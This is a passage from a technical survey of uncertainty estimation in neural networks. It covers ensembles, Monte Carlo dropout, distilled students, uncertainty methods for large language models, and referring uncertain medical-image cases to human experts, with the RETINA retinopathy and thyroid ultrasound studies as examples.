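The formula also contains no labels, so assigning random classes to all the training images would leave the variance unchanged. The score can therefore identify an unfamiliar image, but not whether a familiar-looking image lies between two classes, where many of a classifier's mistakes occur. It would need to be used alongside the classifier's own confidence for referral. It suits exploration better, since an agent benefits from seeking out what it has not seen. In a three-dimensional maze, this method was the only one tested that reached the goal in every run.

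### Members, size and ranking

The designs preserve different parts of the ensemble's signal, and the available tests cover only some of them.

| Design | Ensemble required | What the student represents | Tests of its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | yes | each member | unfamiliar images |
| Latent factor model | yes | the average, the spread and how errors go together | unfamiliar images |
| Credal student | yes | the extremes for each class | unfamiliar images; withholding tissue images |
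| DUDES | yes | the spread for the predicted class | removing uncertain pixels |
| Contextual similarity distillation | no | the variance of a theoretical ensemble | unfamiliar images |

Hydra represents the ensemble members most literally, with one head for each, but it retained very little of their disagreement. The student that came closest to its ensemble in the size of the spread was DUDES, which represents the least about individual members. Extra outputs don't help if training does little to make them differ.

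A router that refers a fixed share of cases needs a score that ranks the student's own mistakes above its correct answers. Only the tests on tissue images and street scenes come close to measuring this. The other rankings come from out-of-distribution benchmarks, and a score that does well on those can do worse at finding mistakes, as mutual information did on CIFAR-100. Anyone choosing between these students for referral should therefore compare them with each other, and with the plain confidence of an average student, on labeled cases from the intended use.

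## Dropout and distillation for language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks small enough to train many times. With a large language model, training even a second ensemble member may take more computing power than a project has. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that training an ensemble takes about three times the peak memory of training a single model, and describes this as prohibitive above 30 billion parameters. Training the members one after another would avoid the extra memory but not the extra computation.

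The output is also harder to score because a language model produces a sequence of tokens instead of one class, and two sequences can differ in almost every word and still mean the same thing.

### Wording and meaning

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that can have 100,000 entries or more, so every step is a classification with its own entropy. Adding up these entropies over a whole answer mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about phrasing.

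An example from *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) shows how entropy over texts differs from entropy over final answers. The question is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. Of three sampled responses, two reach the answer 3 in different words and one reaches 4. All three texts are different, so the entropy over texts is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples. The entropy over answers is 0.92 bits. If the third response had also reached 3, the entropy over answers would have been 0, while the entropy over texts would still have been 1.58 bits.

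Counting answers works when they are numbers or multiple-choice options. For free-form text, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. A second language model usually groups the answers by checking whether two answers imply each other.

All the samples come from one model, so semantic entropy corresponds to the entropy of a single ensemble member, not to disagreement between members. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the score is zero, as it is for input D in the four-member table. Catching some of these mistakes would require several different models, or a good imitation of them.

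### Models trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout would be the cheapest substitute for an ensemble, but many language models are trained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from the original hidden-layer rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from around 2019. The report on the 2023 LLaMA models does not mention dropout. The companies behind the strongest closed models rarely publish such details, but NVIDIA's reports on its open models, *Nemotron-H* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), both specify "no dropout".

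Dropout protects against memorising the training examples, but a model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to memorise it. Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout still helps by pretraining BERT, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the models worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise reports that its transformers did considerably better without dropout.

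Dropout may return to pretraining if developers run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for overfitting when a model trains on the same text many times. Dropout remains common in fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset.

The variance formula for a linear layer doesn't apply directly to a transformer, even one that has dropout. According to *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), the mask usually acts on the output of each sublayer, just before the model adds that output to its running total. The next sublayer divides the total by its root-mean-square size. Applying dropout at a rate of 0.1 to every entry of a vector leaves the average of each entry unchanged but raises the mean square by about 11%, so the normalised entries are roughly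 5% smaller. The effect is weaker in a real model because the mask doesn't cover the running total, but the average over masks still differs from the output of the full network.

### Adding noise only at inference

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues consider Monte Carlo dropout infeasible for many popular language models because these models don't include dropout. An engineer can add dropout masks to a model that was trained without them, but its answers may get worse because it wasn't trained with units missing.

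Instead, they added a small amount of random noise, between 0 and 0.07, to the internal activations in layers 20 to 32 of Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. They drew new noise for each sampled answer but used the same values in every layer, since independent noise might cancel out. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with ten answers per question. Adding the noise to ordinary sampling raised the AUROC for detecting wrong majority answers from 0.716 to 0.761, and accuracy rose slightly, from 23.6% to 24.1%.

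So the noise improved the ranking, at least for this weak model. But the noise's range is set by hand, like a fixed dropout rate, and doesn't depend on how much training data resembled the question, so the improvement doesn't show that the noise measures what the model failed to learn.

Results also vary among models that do have dropout. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) tested 19 transformers with 100 masked passes per example and reports that ordinary inference did better than Monte Carlo dropout for some of them.

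### Dropout and ensembles in adapters

Fine-tuning offers another place to introduce variation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ of a layer and learns only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000. An engineer can therefore train several adapters, store them with one copy of the model and treat them as an ensemble, although each query still needs one pass through the model per adapter.

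*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares such ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for school science questions from ARC-Challenge, which the adapters had trained on, and for college physics questions after training on easier science questions.

| Method | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, physics | NLL, physics | Accuracy, physics |
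|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 0.164 | 0.384 | 2.25 | 42.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.137 | 0.331 | 2.02 | 46.5% |
| Adapter ensemble | 0.135 | 0.268 | 1.50 | 44.4% |
| Learned rank mask | 0.056 | 0.155 | 1.25 | 47.2% |

Dropout and the ensemble improved calibration by similar amounts on the familiar questions. The ensemble did better on the physics questions, but both methods had a higher (worse) NLL there than the 1.39 that results from giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

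The last row is the paper's own method, which is closely related to dropout. It treats a rank-8 adapter as a sum of eight components, switches each one on or off at random, and averages over ten such masks. Training sets each component's probability, using the same smooth approximation as concrete dropout. Most of the improvement over ordinary dropout may come from learning these probabilities, though the two methods also mask different things.

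Rankings of adapter methods don't transfer reliably between papers. *C-LoRA* (2025) reports an NLL of 1.42 for its own Bayesian adapter on the physics questions, compared with 1.58 for an ensemble. In the 2026 comparison, C-LoRA's NLL was 1.88 and the ensemble's was 1.50. That comparison also doesn't measure how well the scores rank mistakes, so it doesn't show which method would be best for routing.

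*RewardUQ* (2026) describes placing a single dropout layer just before the output layer of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. This saves computation but, like other last-layer dropout, doesn't capture uncertainty in the earlier layers.

### What disagreement reveals

A more general question is how much of a language model's ignorance any ensemble could reveal. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, answer it by splitting the loss, which is the average NLL of the next token. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, $E$, because text is not fully predictable. The rest is reducible, and it has two parts:

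$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss of the members and $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction. The visible part, called the spread, is the reduction in loss from combining the members, and it is zero if they all agree. The invisible part contains the errors that remain after combining them, including any that all members share.

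Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly combine predictions by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and two members give one of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The combined prediction for that token is 0.75, and the spread is 0.11 nats whichever token comes next. Mutual information for the same predictions is 0.10 nats. The two measures are always close when the members' predictions are similar.

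Treating the whole reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty requires well-calibrated models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public models and found that the loss fell by less than 0.34%. This suggests the models were already well calibrated, although a more flexible correction might have revealed larger calibration errors.

Disagreement between ensemble members may reveal only a small part of what a model has failed to learn. A model with 2.8 million parameters, trained to predict text one character at a time, had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte. The estimated minimum was 0.593, which leaves 0.949 bits reducible. Combining two independently trained copies lowered the loss by 0.030 bits, or about 3% of the reducible part. Adjusting for the small size of the ensemble doubles this to about 6%, which is the share of the reducible loss that would have appeared as disagreement.

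Larger models disagree less, but the decline is slow. Across several families of public models and their own character models, the spread fell in proportion to

$$N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore keeps between 63% and 83% of the spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that difficult tokens are responsible, because disagreement about them falls more slowly and makes up a growing share of the total.

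The invisible part of the loss fell faster than the spread in every family. For pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the spread to 76% of its original value and the invisible loss to 53%. If the two parts had been equal at first, disagreement would then have revealed 59% of the reducible loss, up from 50%. The actual increase in the visible share is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how predictable text is, and for some estimates of $E$ the share hardly rises. The exponents for the spread don't depend on $E$.

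The ranking test measured which score best identified the tokens where each model's prediction differed most from that of a much stronger model, such as Qwen2.5-72B. Among the larger public models, the spread did better than a single model's entropy. This is encouraging for anyone who can run several models, although the test covered only individual tokens, not whole answers.

In most tests on ordinary text, however, a larger single model had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolate the trends for Pythia and estimate that an ensemble of two would overtake a single model twice the size of each member only when each member had between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters. On specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where members disagree more, many ensembles already did better than the larger model. This result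 qualifies the finding by Abe and colleagues that a single network can match an ensemble.

### How shared training reduces disagreement

Engineers can save computation by training one model part of the way, making copies and finishing each copy separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the consequences with character models of up to 170 million parameters. Each copy continued on the same remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent training, the share of the spread lost was approximately

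$$0.857 \times (\text{shared fraction of training})^{0.445}$$

The table applies this formula to an ensemble of two.

| Training shared | Spread lost | Training computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Sharing half the training saves a quarter of the computation but loses almost two-thirds of the disagreement, which is a poor tradeoff for uncertainty estimation. The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiment's latest branch came after 62.5% of training. Each setting also had only one original model and one independent model for comparison, so the exact coefficients could change with more runs.

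Adapters preserve less of the spread between independent models than copies that update all their weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the model after the same 62.5% of training and trained two adapters on the remaining data. The adapter pairs kept only 9% to 18% of the spread, compared with 25% to 38% for the full copies. Raising the rank to half the model's width didn't close the gap. In practice, the members of an adapter ensemble share all of their pretraining, which is usually much more than 62.5% of training, so they are likely to share most of the mistakes learned there.

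An adapter ensemble can still be useful for the task its adapters were trained on. Dominik Mühlematter and others reported good diversity and calibration for such ensembles in classification, but they compared the ensembles with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Members can make different predictions on a new task and still agree on everything that comes from those shared weights. That would also fit the physics results, where the adapter ensemble was better calibrated than a single adapter but still badly overconfident.

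Forcing ensemble members to disagree does not solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a copy of the model for differing from the original, and the spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain from combining them.

They did not measure Monte Carlo dropout, so any conclusion about it is an inference. All its masked networks come from one completed training run and therefore share everything that run learned, which is consistent with Fort and colleagues' earlier finding that dropout samples stay close to one solution. The formula can't be used to estimate the loss of spread here, because it gives 86% when all training is shared, whereas identical models would have no spread. A higher dropout rate can make the outputs differ as much as one likes, but the experiment with forced disagreement suggests that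 a larger spread is of little use if it comes from worse predictions.

### Distilling a large model into small drafts

Another way to save computation is to estimate a large model's uncertainty from the disagreement among small models. Many systems already run a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time, which the large target model then checks in a single pass. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of these draft models to estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty.

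Let $q_1$ to $q_K$ be the drafts' predictions for the next token, $\bar q$ their average and $p_T$ the average prediction over plausible versions of the target. The estimate is the average divergence from the drafts to the target, which splits in the same way as the loss in average distillation:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{variance term}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)}_{\text{bias term}}$$

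The variance term is the mutual information among the drafts. The bias term measures how far their average is from the target's. A single proxy model is trained to approximate $p_T$ by imitating a freshly perturbed copy of the target at each step. This works because the proxy learns the average of the copies, which is also why average distillation loses disagreement.

The equation is exact, but its left side is the target's epistemic uncertainty only if the drafts vary the way plausible versions of the target would. Suppose every version of the target gives a token a probability of 0.9, so they don't disagree, while two weak drafts give 0.6 and 0.4. The variance term is 0.03 bits and the bias term is 0.74, so the method's estimate is 0.77 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it because the drafts are weak.

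Park, Yeom and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and 3-billion-parameter Llama models as drafts, with problems from GSM8K. In their preferred method, six drafts learn from the target's answers, and each group of drafts uses a separate part of the data. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the uncertainty estimates and their rank correlation with the reference values.

| Drafts | Error | Rank correlation |
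|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| Trained on separate data, with noise in the starting weights | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Trained on separate data, without that noise | 0.204 | 0.917 |
| One trained draft, run six times with noise | 0.215 | 0.918 |

Training cut the error by 38%. Leaving out noise in the starting weights seems to have mattered more than the variety of the data, to which Park, Yeom and colleagues attribute the improvement. In the table, drafts trained on separate data but with noisy starting weights did hardly better than untrained ones. Three drafts trained on a single part of the data had an error of 0.205, almost the same as six drafts trained on two parts.

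For a router that refers a fixed share of cases, the relevant column is rank correlation, where all the trained versions do equally well. The single draft with added noise is the most practical of them, since using six separate drafts hardly replaces the ensemble with one student. Both the single draft and the six separate drafts still need six passes.

The reference values are a more basic problem. Park, Yeom and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one target model and treated three noisy copies as samples from the posterior. They did not train several 8-billion-parameter models for comparison. A low error therefore shows that the drafts can predict how the target responds to this noise. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results on shared training suggest that independently trained models would also disagree in other ways.

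Detecting wrong answers is a better test because it doesn't depend on the simulated posterior. The comparison method, TokUR, runs the target model itself three times with perturbed weights.

| Method | AUROC for wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TokUR | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| Untrained drafts | 0.785 | 0.076 |
| Trained drafts | 0.784 | 0.058 |

The trained drafts matched TokUR, but so did drafts with no distillation. Distillation improved calibration slightly and left the ranking unchanged. The comparison doesn't include the target's own entropy, the simplest score, which would need no drafts, so it is also unclear how much the drafts improve on it.

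The savings depend on whether the pass needed for the bias term is counted. One table in the paper lists the computation for the six drafts as 0.75 times TokUR's, and another lists it as 1.08 times. The lower figure matches the drafts alone, which total 18 billion parameters against 24 billion for TokUR's three passes through the target. The higher figure adds the 8-billion-parameter pass for the bias term. Using drafts with 1 billion parameters each lowers the total to 0.58 times TokUR's, with an AUROC of 0.778. Park, Yeom and colleagues call the extra computation negligible because the drafts are already running to speed up the target, but a system that uses a single draft for this purpose would have to add five more.

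### Dirichlet students of a language model

Distillation into a single model is easier when the answer is one of a few classes. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B with adapters to output a Dirichlet distribution, using the likelihood loss described earlier. Their teacher was the same model run with several differently worded instructions, each weighted by its performance on validation data. Because the teacher has only one set of weights, disagreement among its predictions shows how sensitive the model is to the wording of the task, not how separately trained models would differ.

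The table gives the ECE on four text-classification datasets.

| Dataset | Teacher | Average student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
| YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 |

The Dirichlet student was better calibrated than its teacher on three datasets and much worse calibrated on the fourth. It was also 11 to 36 times faster. On the Yahoo questions, the student took 268 seconds to test and the teacher took 9,852.

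The results are less clear on unfamiliar text. Nemani and colleagues trained students on Amazon reviews and tested them on the other datasets. On YouTube comments, the Dirichlet student had higher total uncertainty than the teacher (0.59 nats compared with 0.25) but lower disagreement (0.03 compared with 0.08). On Yahoo questions, its total uncertainty rose to 2.16 nats, close to the 2.30 of an even split between ten classes, while its disagreement was again lower than the teacher's. The student became less certain on unfamiliar text but classified most of that uncertainty as ambiguity in the data.

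A router could still use the student's uncertainty estimates. The student's total uncertainty separated YouTube comments from Amazon reviews with an AUROC of 0.96, and its disagreement did so with an AUROC of 0.90. But its split between the two kinds of uncertainty would mislead someone deciding whether to collect more training data. Nemani and colleagues acknowledge that the student can underestimate epistemic uncertainty and that they tested only classification. Extending the method to free text would be difficult because the likelihood loss breaks down with large vocabularies.

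### Probes that predict semantic entropy

For free text, a student can predict the final uncertainty score directly, as DUDES does for images. Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed such a method for semantic entropy in 2024. They sample several answers to each training question and compute the semantic entropy of those answers. They then train a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict from the language model's internal activations whether that entropy is high or low. For a new question, the probe needs only the activations from one run of the model, which avoids sampling more answers and grouping them by meaning.

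The probe is trained to predict how much one model's answers would vary, so even a perfect probe would miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also caution, citing Kossen and colleagues, that detectors trained in this way can perform worse when the questions in use differ from those in training.

In a related 2026 comparison with a different target, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's internal activations to predict how far its next-token prediction was from that of a much stronger model. For the larger public models, disagreement between ensemble members ranked these gaps better than the probe did. The probe takes far less compute to run, so it may still be the better choice when only one model is available.

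## Referring uncertain cases to a human expert

A referral test ranks the cases in a test set by the model's uncertainty, sets aside the most uncertain share for an expert, and scores the model on the rest. A clinic that needs 95% accuracy can use the resulting curve of accuracy against referral rate to find the lowest referral rate that achieves it, and so the experts' workload. If its doctors have time for only 20% of the cases, the clinic can instead use the curve to estimate accuracy on the other 80%. Both uses depend on the clinic's patients resembling those in the test set.

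### The RETINA benchmark

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built a set of referral tests called RETINA in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Specialists grade it from eye scans on a scale of 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced). RETINA reduces these grades to a yes-or-no question of whether the disease is moderate or worse, which is when a patient should see an eye specialist under international guidelines.

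The training data are 35,126 scans from the United States, about a fifth of them positive, and another 42,670 scans from the same collection serve as familiar test cases. For the country shift, the same models classify 2,929 noisier scans from India, taken of different patients with different cameras. For the severity shift, the models train only on scans of grades 0 to 2 and then classify scans of grades 3 and 4.

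Every network is a ResNet-50. The ensemble has three members, and the dropout model is one network that makes five passes per scan. Dropout therefore needs a third as many training runs as the ensemble but more computation per scan. The referral score is total uncertainty.

RETINA's main measure is AUC, the chance that the model gives a random diseased eye a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one, counting only the scans it does not refer. This AUC differs from the AUROC for detecting errors. The table gives AUC and accuracy in percent with no scans referred, half referred and 70% referred.

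| Scans | Method | AUC: none / 50% / 70% | Accuracy: none / 50% / 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Single network | 87.4 / 91.1 / 94.9 | 88.6 / 95.9 / 96.5 |
| US | Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 / 95.3 / 97.4 | 90.9 / 97.4 / 98.1 |
| US | Ensemble of 3 | 90.3 / 91.7 / 95.0 | 90.3 / 97.2 / 97.9 |
| US | 3 dropout networks | 92.5 / 95.8 / 97.7 | 91.6 / 97.8 / 98.4 |
| India | Single network | 92.2 / 80.1 / 55.4 | 86.2 / 87.6 / 85.4 |
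| India | Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 / 87.4 / 65.3 | 86.8 / 88.1 / 88.2 |
| India | Ensemble of 3 | 94.2 / 91.2 / 67.4 | 87.5 / 92.4 / 90.1 |
| India | 3 dropout networks | 94.1 / 86.8 / 62.3 | 87.6 / 88.0 / 87.7 |

On US scans, dropout had a higher AUC than the ensemble at all three referral rates, although their accuracies were nearly the same. Some of that lead probably comes from training with dropout rather than from sampling, since the ensemble's members trained without it.

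An earlier version of the benchmark separates the two effects. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) ran the same trained networks once without dropout masks and 100 times with them. Before referral, the AUC was about 82% either way. After they referred half the scans, the AUC was 87.8% with the masks and 84.9% without, and accuracy was 91.3% with them and 86.1% without. So sampling improved the ranking, at least in these networks, which had about a tenth as many weights as a ResNet-50.

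### What happened on the Indian scans

Before referral, all four methods in the table had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the US scans, so the AUC does not suggest a problem with the Indian scans. Britain's National Health Service recommends that an automated system detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the two dropout methods met this standard on the US scans, but essentially every method met it on the Indian scans.

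Referral lowered the AUC, although it should have raised it further. With 70% of scans referred, the AUC fell from 94.0% to 65.3% for dropout and from 94.2% to 67.4% for the ensemble. Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring scans by uncertainty was no better here than referring them at random.

The accuracy figures are less severe, and they allow a more direct calculation of the share of each model's mistakes that reached the expert. If a model is wrong on 13.2% of all scans and on 11.9% of the half it keeps, then it keeps 45% of its mistakes and refers the other 55% to the expert.

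| Method | US, 50% referred | US, 70% referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Single network | 82% | 91% | 55% | 68% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86% | 94% | 55% | 73% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 86% | 94% | 70% | 76% |
| Mean-field network | 81% | 91% | 75% | 86% |

On US scans, dropout and the ensemble were equally good at identifying their own errors, but on Indian scans dropout was hardly better than chance. The ensemble kept a real advantage on Indian scans when 50% were referred, but lost most of it at 70%. A hospital using the US results to plan for Indian scans would have expected dropout to be 97.4% accurate on the half that were not referred, but its accuracy was 88.1%.

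The last row shows a Bayesian network that learns a separate mean and variance for each weight. It was among the weakest methods on US scans, with an AUC of 83.3% before referral, but it found far more of its own mistakes on Indian scans than dropout did. Its calibration was worse than dropout's, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13 compared with 0.09, so neither its calibration nor its US results gave a reason to choose it.

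### Why accuracy and AUC disagree

An invented example with 200 scans shows how referral can raise accuracy and lower AUC. The model classifies a scan as diseased if it predicts a probability of disease above 0.5.

| Scans | True state | Model's probability of disease | After referring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | healthy | 0.01 | kept |
| 4 | diseased | 0.99 | kept |
| 6 | diseased | 0.01 | kept |
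| 45 | healthy | 0.30 | referred |
| 5 | healthy | 0.55 | referred |
| 5 | diseased | 0.45 | referred |
| 45 | diseased | 0.60 | referred |

The model's accuracy rises from 92% on the full set (16 mistakes) to 94% on the 100 scans it keeps (6 mistakes), but its AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.70. Referral removes 50 of the 60 diseased eyes, nearly all of which the model had ranked correctly. The model confidently classifies six of the ten that remain as healthy. These errors have little effect on accuracy because the other 90 scans are healthy and easy to classify, but they lower AUC sharply because it gives the ten diseased eyes as much weight in total as the 90 healthy ones.

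The dropout results on Indian scans must have had a similar cause. If the kept scans had been half diseased and half healthy, an accuracy of 88% would guarantee an AUC of at least 76%, but the AUC was 65%. The kept scans were therefore mostly of one class, and the model did badly on the other. The published averages don't show which class that was. This matters a great deal because if the model confidently labels a diseased eye healthy, no expert will see the scan.

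AUC also has a weakness at high referral rates. Band and colleagues point out that a model eventually has to refer scans on which it is both confident and correct, which can lower the AUC even if its uncertainty estimates are reasonable. A clinic would learn more from the number of diseased eyes missed at its own referral rate than from either summary.

### Possible causes and a partial remedy

The different mix of grades in India explains little of the failure. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian scans to match the US proportions, the referral curves improved only slightly. They suspect that differences in the cameras or the patients are responsible.

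In the 2019 version, by Filos and colleagues, referral helped on Indian scans. Referring half of them raised dropout's AUC from 74.0% to 79.9% and the ensemble's from 76.2% to 80.8%. Those networks started from a much lower AUC, so they may have made more mistakes with high uncertainty, which referral could remove. The image processing also differed, and the 2019 results stop at a referral rate of 50%, before the steepest part of the later decline.

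A few hundred labeled local scans can help in choosing training settings. Band and colleagues repeated their search for these settings after adding 733 Indian scans to the validation data but not the training data. This improved dropout but not the ensemble. Averaged over all referral rates, dropout's AUC on the Indian test scans rose from 79.7% to 86.1% and its accuracy from 88.9% to 90.8%, with almost no loss on US scans.

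A fixed threshold would have made the problem worse. When Band and colleagues used total uncertainty to tell Indian scans from US ones, the AUROC was 0.376 for dropout and 0.417 for the ensemble. Both values are below 0.5, so both models were usually more certain about the unfamiliar Indian scans, and a threshold set in the US would probably have referred a smaller share of those scans.

### Severe disease

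Results were better under the severity shift. All the severe scans are positive, so AUC is undefined and accuracy is the share of diseased eyes detected. Dropout detected 86.4% before referral and, after half the scans were referred, 99.5% of the rest. The three-member ensemble rose from 74.5% to 89.8%, and the single network from 74.4% to 93.2%. The ensemble did about as well as the single network before referral and worse after it.

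Band and colleagues had expected a good model to recognize severe disease but be less certain about it. Dropout was usually more certain about the severe scans than about the others, and using its uncertainty to tell them apart gave an AUROC of 0.349. Its certainty was mostly justified, since many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of moderate ones. Dropout would have ranked below the ensemble (AUROC 0.568) on a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although it was much better at the actual task.

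### Total uncertainty or disagreement as the referral score

RETINA ranks scans by total uncertainty because both noise in the image and gaps in the model's knowledge can cause a wrong diagnosis. The alternative is to refer the cases on which the ensemble's members disagree most.

Choosing between disagreement and total uncertainty to decide which cases to refer may make little difference. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles and dropout, into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training images of the ambiguous kind, but they put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. These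 figures don't directly compare disagreement with total uncertainty, but if both parts rank images similarly, their sum will usually rank them similarly too.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested referral directly and found little room for improvement. Averaged over all referral rates, every method except a specialized detector of unfamiliar images was more than 91% accurate on the images it kept, and only a few did better than an ordinary network.

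A correlation of 0.78 still allows real differences, however, and a 2026 medical test found one. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* compared scores from the same five-member ensemble on 5,000 images. It measured the error rate among kept cases, averaged over all referral rates (the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC).

| Score | Average error rate among kept cases |
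|---|---|
| Ensemble, mutual information | 4.5% |
| Ensemble, variance of the members' predictions | 3.6% |
| Ensemble, confidence of the average prediction | 3.1% |
| Single network, confidence | 3.2% |

With two classes, confidence and total uncertainty rank cases identically, so the third row also applies to total uncertainty. Disagreement was the worst of the three scores, and a single network's confidence beat it with a fifth of the computation. The thyroid study's complete triage policy also sends cases with middling probabilities to a radiologist. This policy suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of malignant nodules when it used mutual information and 0.14% when it used confidence. Using confidence sent only slightly more images to radiologists (32.3% against 31.1%).

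Other recent comparisons mostly agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) both found that total uncertainty was the best criterion for rejecting predictions on CoverType, a forest-type dataset. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), language models that could decline to answer had a lower AURC with total uncertainty than with either part alone. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that confidence was better than mutual information for rejecting mistakes on CIFAR-100, but mutual information was more informative for detecting unfamiliar images.

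Paplhám (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, gives a theoretical account of this pattern. If the true values of both kinds of uncertainty were known, the best score for deciding which cases to keep would be a weighted average:

$$s(x) = (1-w)\cdot\text{aleatoric}(x) + w\cdot\text{epistemic}(x)$$

Equal weights rank cases by total uncertainty, which is right when every mistake counts. If only avoidable mistakes count, meaning those a perfect model would not make, all the weight should go on the epistemic part. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) argues for counting only avoidable mistakes and proposes a model that abstains only where its training data were insufficient.

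The right weight therefore depends partly on what the expert can do. A doctor who can order another scan or read the patient's history can resolve a case that is ambiguous from the image alone, so total uncertainty is the better score. If the expert sees only the same blurred image, referring the case may not help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), total entropy detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.698, versus 0.639 for the epistemic score. But the task was to classify subjective text, where another reader may be no more likely than the model to give the "correct" label.

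### Referral tests from 2026 and the missing student

The thyroid study also tested its ensemble under a shift, applying it with unchanged thresholds to 614 images from another collection. The share sent to radiologists rose from 31% to 63%. A stricter policy, chosen in advance for this test, sent 84%. The ensemble's disagreement rose on unfamiliar images, as it should, unlike the uncertainty in RETINA. But its decisions on the remaining cases were still unreliable. Of the nodules it recommended for biopsy, 62% were malignant, compared with 95% on the original data. Part of that drop is due to the new collection's lower share of malignant nodules, 38% instead of 71%.

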